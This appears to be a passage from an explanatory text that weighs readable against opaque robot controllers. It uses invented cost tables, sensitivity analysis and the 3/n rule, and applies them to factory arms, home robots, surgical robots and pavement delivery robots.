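The first part is the cost of things going wrong, and the second is the cost of finding out why.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two companies, one with fenced robot arms and one with home robots. Each company's robots do a million tasks and develop 40 faults a year. A fault takes 2 hours to diagnose in a readable model and 10 in an opaque one, and each hour costs $500, including robot downtime. The table leaves out harm because the arms can't harm anyone and, for now, home robots are treated as equally likely to harm someone with either model.

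| | Arm, readable | Arm, opaque | Home robot, readable | Home robot, opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99.0% | 99.5% | 60% | 90% |
| Cost of each failure | $0.50 | $0.50 | $2 | $2 |
| Failures, per year | $5,000 | $2,500 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Diagnosis, per year | $40,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $200,000 |
| **Total** | **$45,000** | $202,500 | $840,000 | **$400,000** |

The opaque model halves the arm's failures, but this saves only $2,500 a year and adds $160,000 in diagnosis costs. Even an opaque model that never failed would save no more than $5,000. In the home, the opaque model adds the same $160,000 but saves $600,000.

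Now suppose the home robot sometimes causes harm, such as a burn or a flooded kitchen, at an average cost of $100,000. The opaque model's $440,000 advantage would cover 4.4 such accidents, so the readable model is cheaper if the opaque one causes more than 4.4 extra accidents per million tasks. By the 3/n rule, the company would need about 680,000 trials without an accident to rule out a rate that high through testing alone. At one minute per trial, those trials would take a single robot almost 16 months.

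### What would reverse the choice

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed.

| Input | The opaque arm becomes cheaper if this is | The readable home robot becomes cheaper if this is |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each failure | Above $32 | Below $0.53 |
| Tasks per year | Above 64 million | Below about 267,000 |
| Faults per year | Below 1 | Above 150 |
| Hours to diagnose an opaque fault | Below about 2.1 | Above 32 |
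| Success rate of the readable model | Below 67.5% | Above 82% |

The cost of a failure is the input most likely to reverse the choice of model for the arm. A dropped bolt costs almost nothing, but if the same arm handled $40 circuit boards and broke one with each failure, the opaque model would be cheaper. The other inputs would reverse the choice only at values that are far from the arm's actual figures or unrealistic, such as less than one fault a year.

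For the home robot, the readable model only has to reach 82%, 8 points below the opaque model's 90%, so the fourth step is worth spending time on. A team that compares the opaque model with a readable one written in an afternoon may conclude that it needs a network when a few months of work on the readable model would have been enough.

The success rates also have to be reliable. Suppose the team tested each model in 50 trials, and the readable model succeeded in 30 and the opaque one in 45. The true rate could then plausibly be from 46% to 72% for the readable model and from 79% to 96% for the opaque one. At 72% and 79%, the readable model would cost $600,000 a year and the opaque one $620,000. The true rates are unlikely to both be at these extremes, but a few hundred trials of each model would settle which one costs less, and the trials cost little compared with a wrong choice.

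The comparison should also include a combined design, in which a readable planner decides what the home robot does next and a network recognises and grips the objects. Suppose this robot succeeds 88% of the time and a fault takes 5 hours to diagnose, because engineers can tell from the log whether the planner or the network failed. Failures then cost $240,000 a year and diagnosis costs $100,000, for a total of $340,000. This design fails slightly more often than the fully opaque one but costs less overall.

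### What the formula leaves out

The yearly saving of $157,500 leaves out development costs. If the arm's readable controller costs an extra $300,000 to engineer, the saving repays that in just under two years. A factory that plans to change its product after one year should buy the opaque model, provided that model really is ready to use.

The formula also assumes that both models have the same number of faults and that people notice all of them. An engineer who reads a policy can remove some faults before the robot starts work, so a readable model may have fewer than 40 a year. An opaque model may have faults that nobody knows about until they hurt someone. Each update can add more faults, and repeating the tests adds to the cost. The formula leaves all of this out, which favours the opaque model.

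Other omissions from the formula favour the readable model. A home robot that fails at four tasks in ten might find few buyers, so it would never do a million tasks a year. The formula includes a $2 cost for each failure but leaves out the lost sales.

The cost of harm raises a different problem, because the company enters $100,000 for a burn without asking the person burned, who may disagree with that amount. Rudin similarly points out that companies selling black boxes for court decisions make the profit, while a prisoner serves the extra years if the score is wrong. Once burns have a price, four of them count as a fair exchange for $440,000. The limit on harm therefore belongs in the second step, where money can't override it, and the formula should compare only designs that have met that limit.

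### A surgical robot

"Surgery" is too broad for the task list, because cutting bone and cutting soft tissue need different controllers. *Surgery 4.0* describes orthopaedic robots that have milled bone for years. The surgeon approves a plan based on scans and matches it to the patient's position, and the robot then follows a programmed sequence to remove the bone while the surgeon supervises. Lasers that correct eyesight work in much the same way. *Surgery 4.0* puts both at level 4 on a scale where level 5 means no surgeon is involved.

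These robots are highly autonomous while they cut, yet people can still read exactly what they will do. This is possible because bone is rigid, so a plan made from a scan still fits during the operation. A designer who follows the six steps can stop at the fourth because the simplest model is good enough.

Soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds, so a fixed plan soon becomes outdated. Most surgical robots avoid this problem by leaving every movement to the surgeon. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) used another scale to classify the robots that the FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports that 86% of them are at level 1 on this scale, where the surgeon has complete control, and 6% are at level 3. The widely used da Vinci robot is at level 1 and makes no decisions of its own to explain.

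For a robot that moves by itself in soft tissue, the simplest candidate is an engineered system. Yee and colleagues note that one such system, STAR, has sewn intestines together in live animals using markers and hand-designed planning software. The markers give the software named points to follow, which is the same job done by the holder that keeps the fenced arm's parts in place. *SurgVIL* (2026) describes such dependence on specialised sensing, planning or control as common among early systems. If the surgeon has time to place markers and they stay in place, the robot may not need a learned policy.

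Newer systems learn from demonstrations instead. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses one network to produce instructions in plain language and another to turn them into movement. The system was tested on eight pig gallbladders, none of them in a living animal, and completed its part of the gallbladder removal on all eight without human help.

According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the robot places the clips and makes the cuts, which it learned to do from about 18,000 demonstrations. When the robot makes a mistake, the first network can replace its normal instruction with a correction, such as "move the right gripper away from me". In one run, the tool was about to clip two tubes instead of one, and a correction redirected it. A surgeon can also correct the robot by speaking to it. The surgeon can therefore read the instructions and usefully step in at that level, although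 nobody can read why the first network chose them. Eight successes in a row are also weak evidence of safety, because the failure rate could still be as high as 31% by the same calculation as the 3/n rule.

Yee and colleagues went further and operated on live animals. They trained a network on 849 demonstrations by surgeons on four rabbits, then used it to remove the appendix from four others. The network moved both instruments, but the surgeon pressed a key to tell it which phase of the operation it was in. The robot could apply the electric current that cuts the tissue only if five conditions were true:

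```
fire = request_strong_enough
       and two_requests_in_a_row
       and cutting_jaw_closed
       and system_armed
       and operator_interlock_released
```

The robot completed three of the four operations. In the fourth, conventional software that monitors the joint limits stopped an arm just as the surgeon handed over control, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

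This applies the fifth step. The network controls the instruments' movement, which is hard to put into rules, while people can read the conditions for the one irreversible action. Those conditions don't include a check that the tissue in the jaw is the appendix, so the surgeon still has to watch.

Yee and colleagues had originally wanted another network to recognise the phase, but in the live operations it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time. In the simulator, a phase network trained on the demonstration videos had already cut the share of runs that reached the tissue and closed the jaw on it safely from 81% to 25%. The researchers solved the problem by having a person indicate the phase with a keypress, which gave up some autonomy where the robot was unreliable and a person could easily do better. They also tried GR00T-H, a VLA for medical robots, but it never managed to reach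 the tissue and close the jaw safely in the simulator, so a broader model did not help with this narrow job.

A company that wanted to use such a robot on people would have to start with the hard limits, some of which may change in the United States. In September, Kelly (2026) reported new draft guidance in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announced a December workshop on the benefits and risks of robots that act autonomously or under remote control. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, finds a compelling case against autonomous black boxes in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. By that standard, an opaque network could be acceptable if it moved the instruments under a surgeon's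 control, but not if it operated alone.

The cost formula adds little here because harm outweighs everything else. If a serious injury costs $2 million (an invented figure), one extra injury in 10,000 operations adds an average of $200 per operation. The company would need about 30,000 operations without an injury to rule out a difference that small by testing alone. Until then, it should keep the surgeon in charge and the conditions for cutting readable.

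### A delivery robot

Starship Technologies and other companies use small wheeled robots to carry food and parcels along pavements at about walking pace. The task is narrow, but the robots share the pavement with children, dogs and distracted pedestrians. Bellone and colleagues think rules or simpler learned models can work well for last-mile delivery vehicles if a person oversees them and can intervene. They give no measurements to support this, so a designer still has to check it step by step.

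The main hard limit is that the robot must not run into people. It has to react within a fraction of a second, too fast for a remote operator, so it needs a checker that brakes by itself. But stopping in the middle of a road may be the most dangerous thing the robot can do, so the team needs a separate rule for crossings.

Several people need explanations, and most need very little. A pedestrian needs to know which way the robot is about to go, and a light or an arrow can show that. A remote operator needs the camera picture and the reason for a stop, such as "path blocked". After an accident, an engineer and an insurer need the recorded images and the messages between the robot's parts.

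The simplest model that might work is mostly readable. Standard software can find the shortest route on a map, and a few rules can set the speed and determine when the robot gives way. Only perception needs a neural network. A laser scanner independent of this network can measure distances for the checker.

The robot's hardest decision is when to cross a road. At 1.3 m/s, it needs 5.4 seconds to cross a 7-metre-wide road, and a car at 50 km/h travels 75 metres in that time. A rule such as "wait if any vehicle is approaching within 100 metres" is easy to understand, but it works only if the network can detect a car at that distance, in rain and at night. The team should therefore focus its tests on this detection. It could also choose routes with fewer crossings or have the operator approve each one.

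Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a delivery involves four crossings, an operator takes 30 seconds to approve each one, and the operator costs $30 an hour. The approvals then cost $1 per delivery, or $1 million a year for a million deliveries. A robot that decided by itself would save this money. But if an accident costs $1 million, one more accident per million deliveries than with the operator, or one per four million crossings, would cancel the saving. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 12 million crossings without an accident to show that its robot is that safe. It could collect them while operators still approve every crossing, by recording what the robot would have done and checking each case where it would have crossed and the operator said no. This would reveal many of the robot's errors before one of them hurts someone, but it would not prove that the robot is safe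 alone, because the operator may miss the same car that the robot misses.
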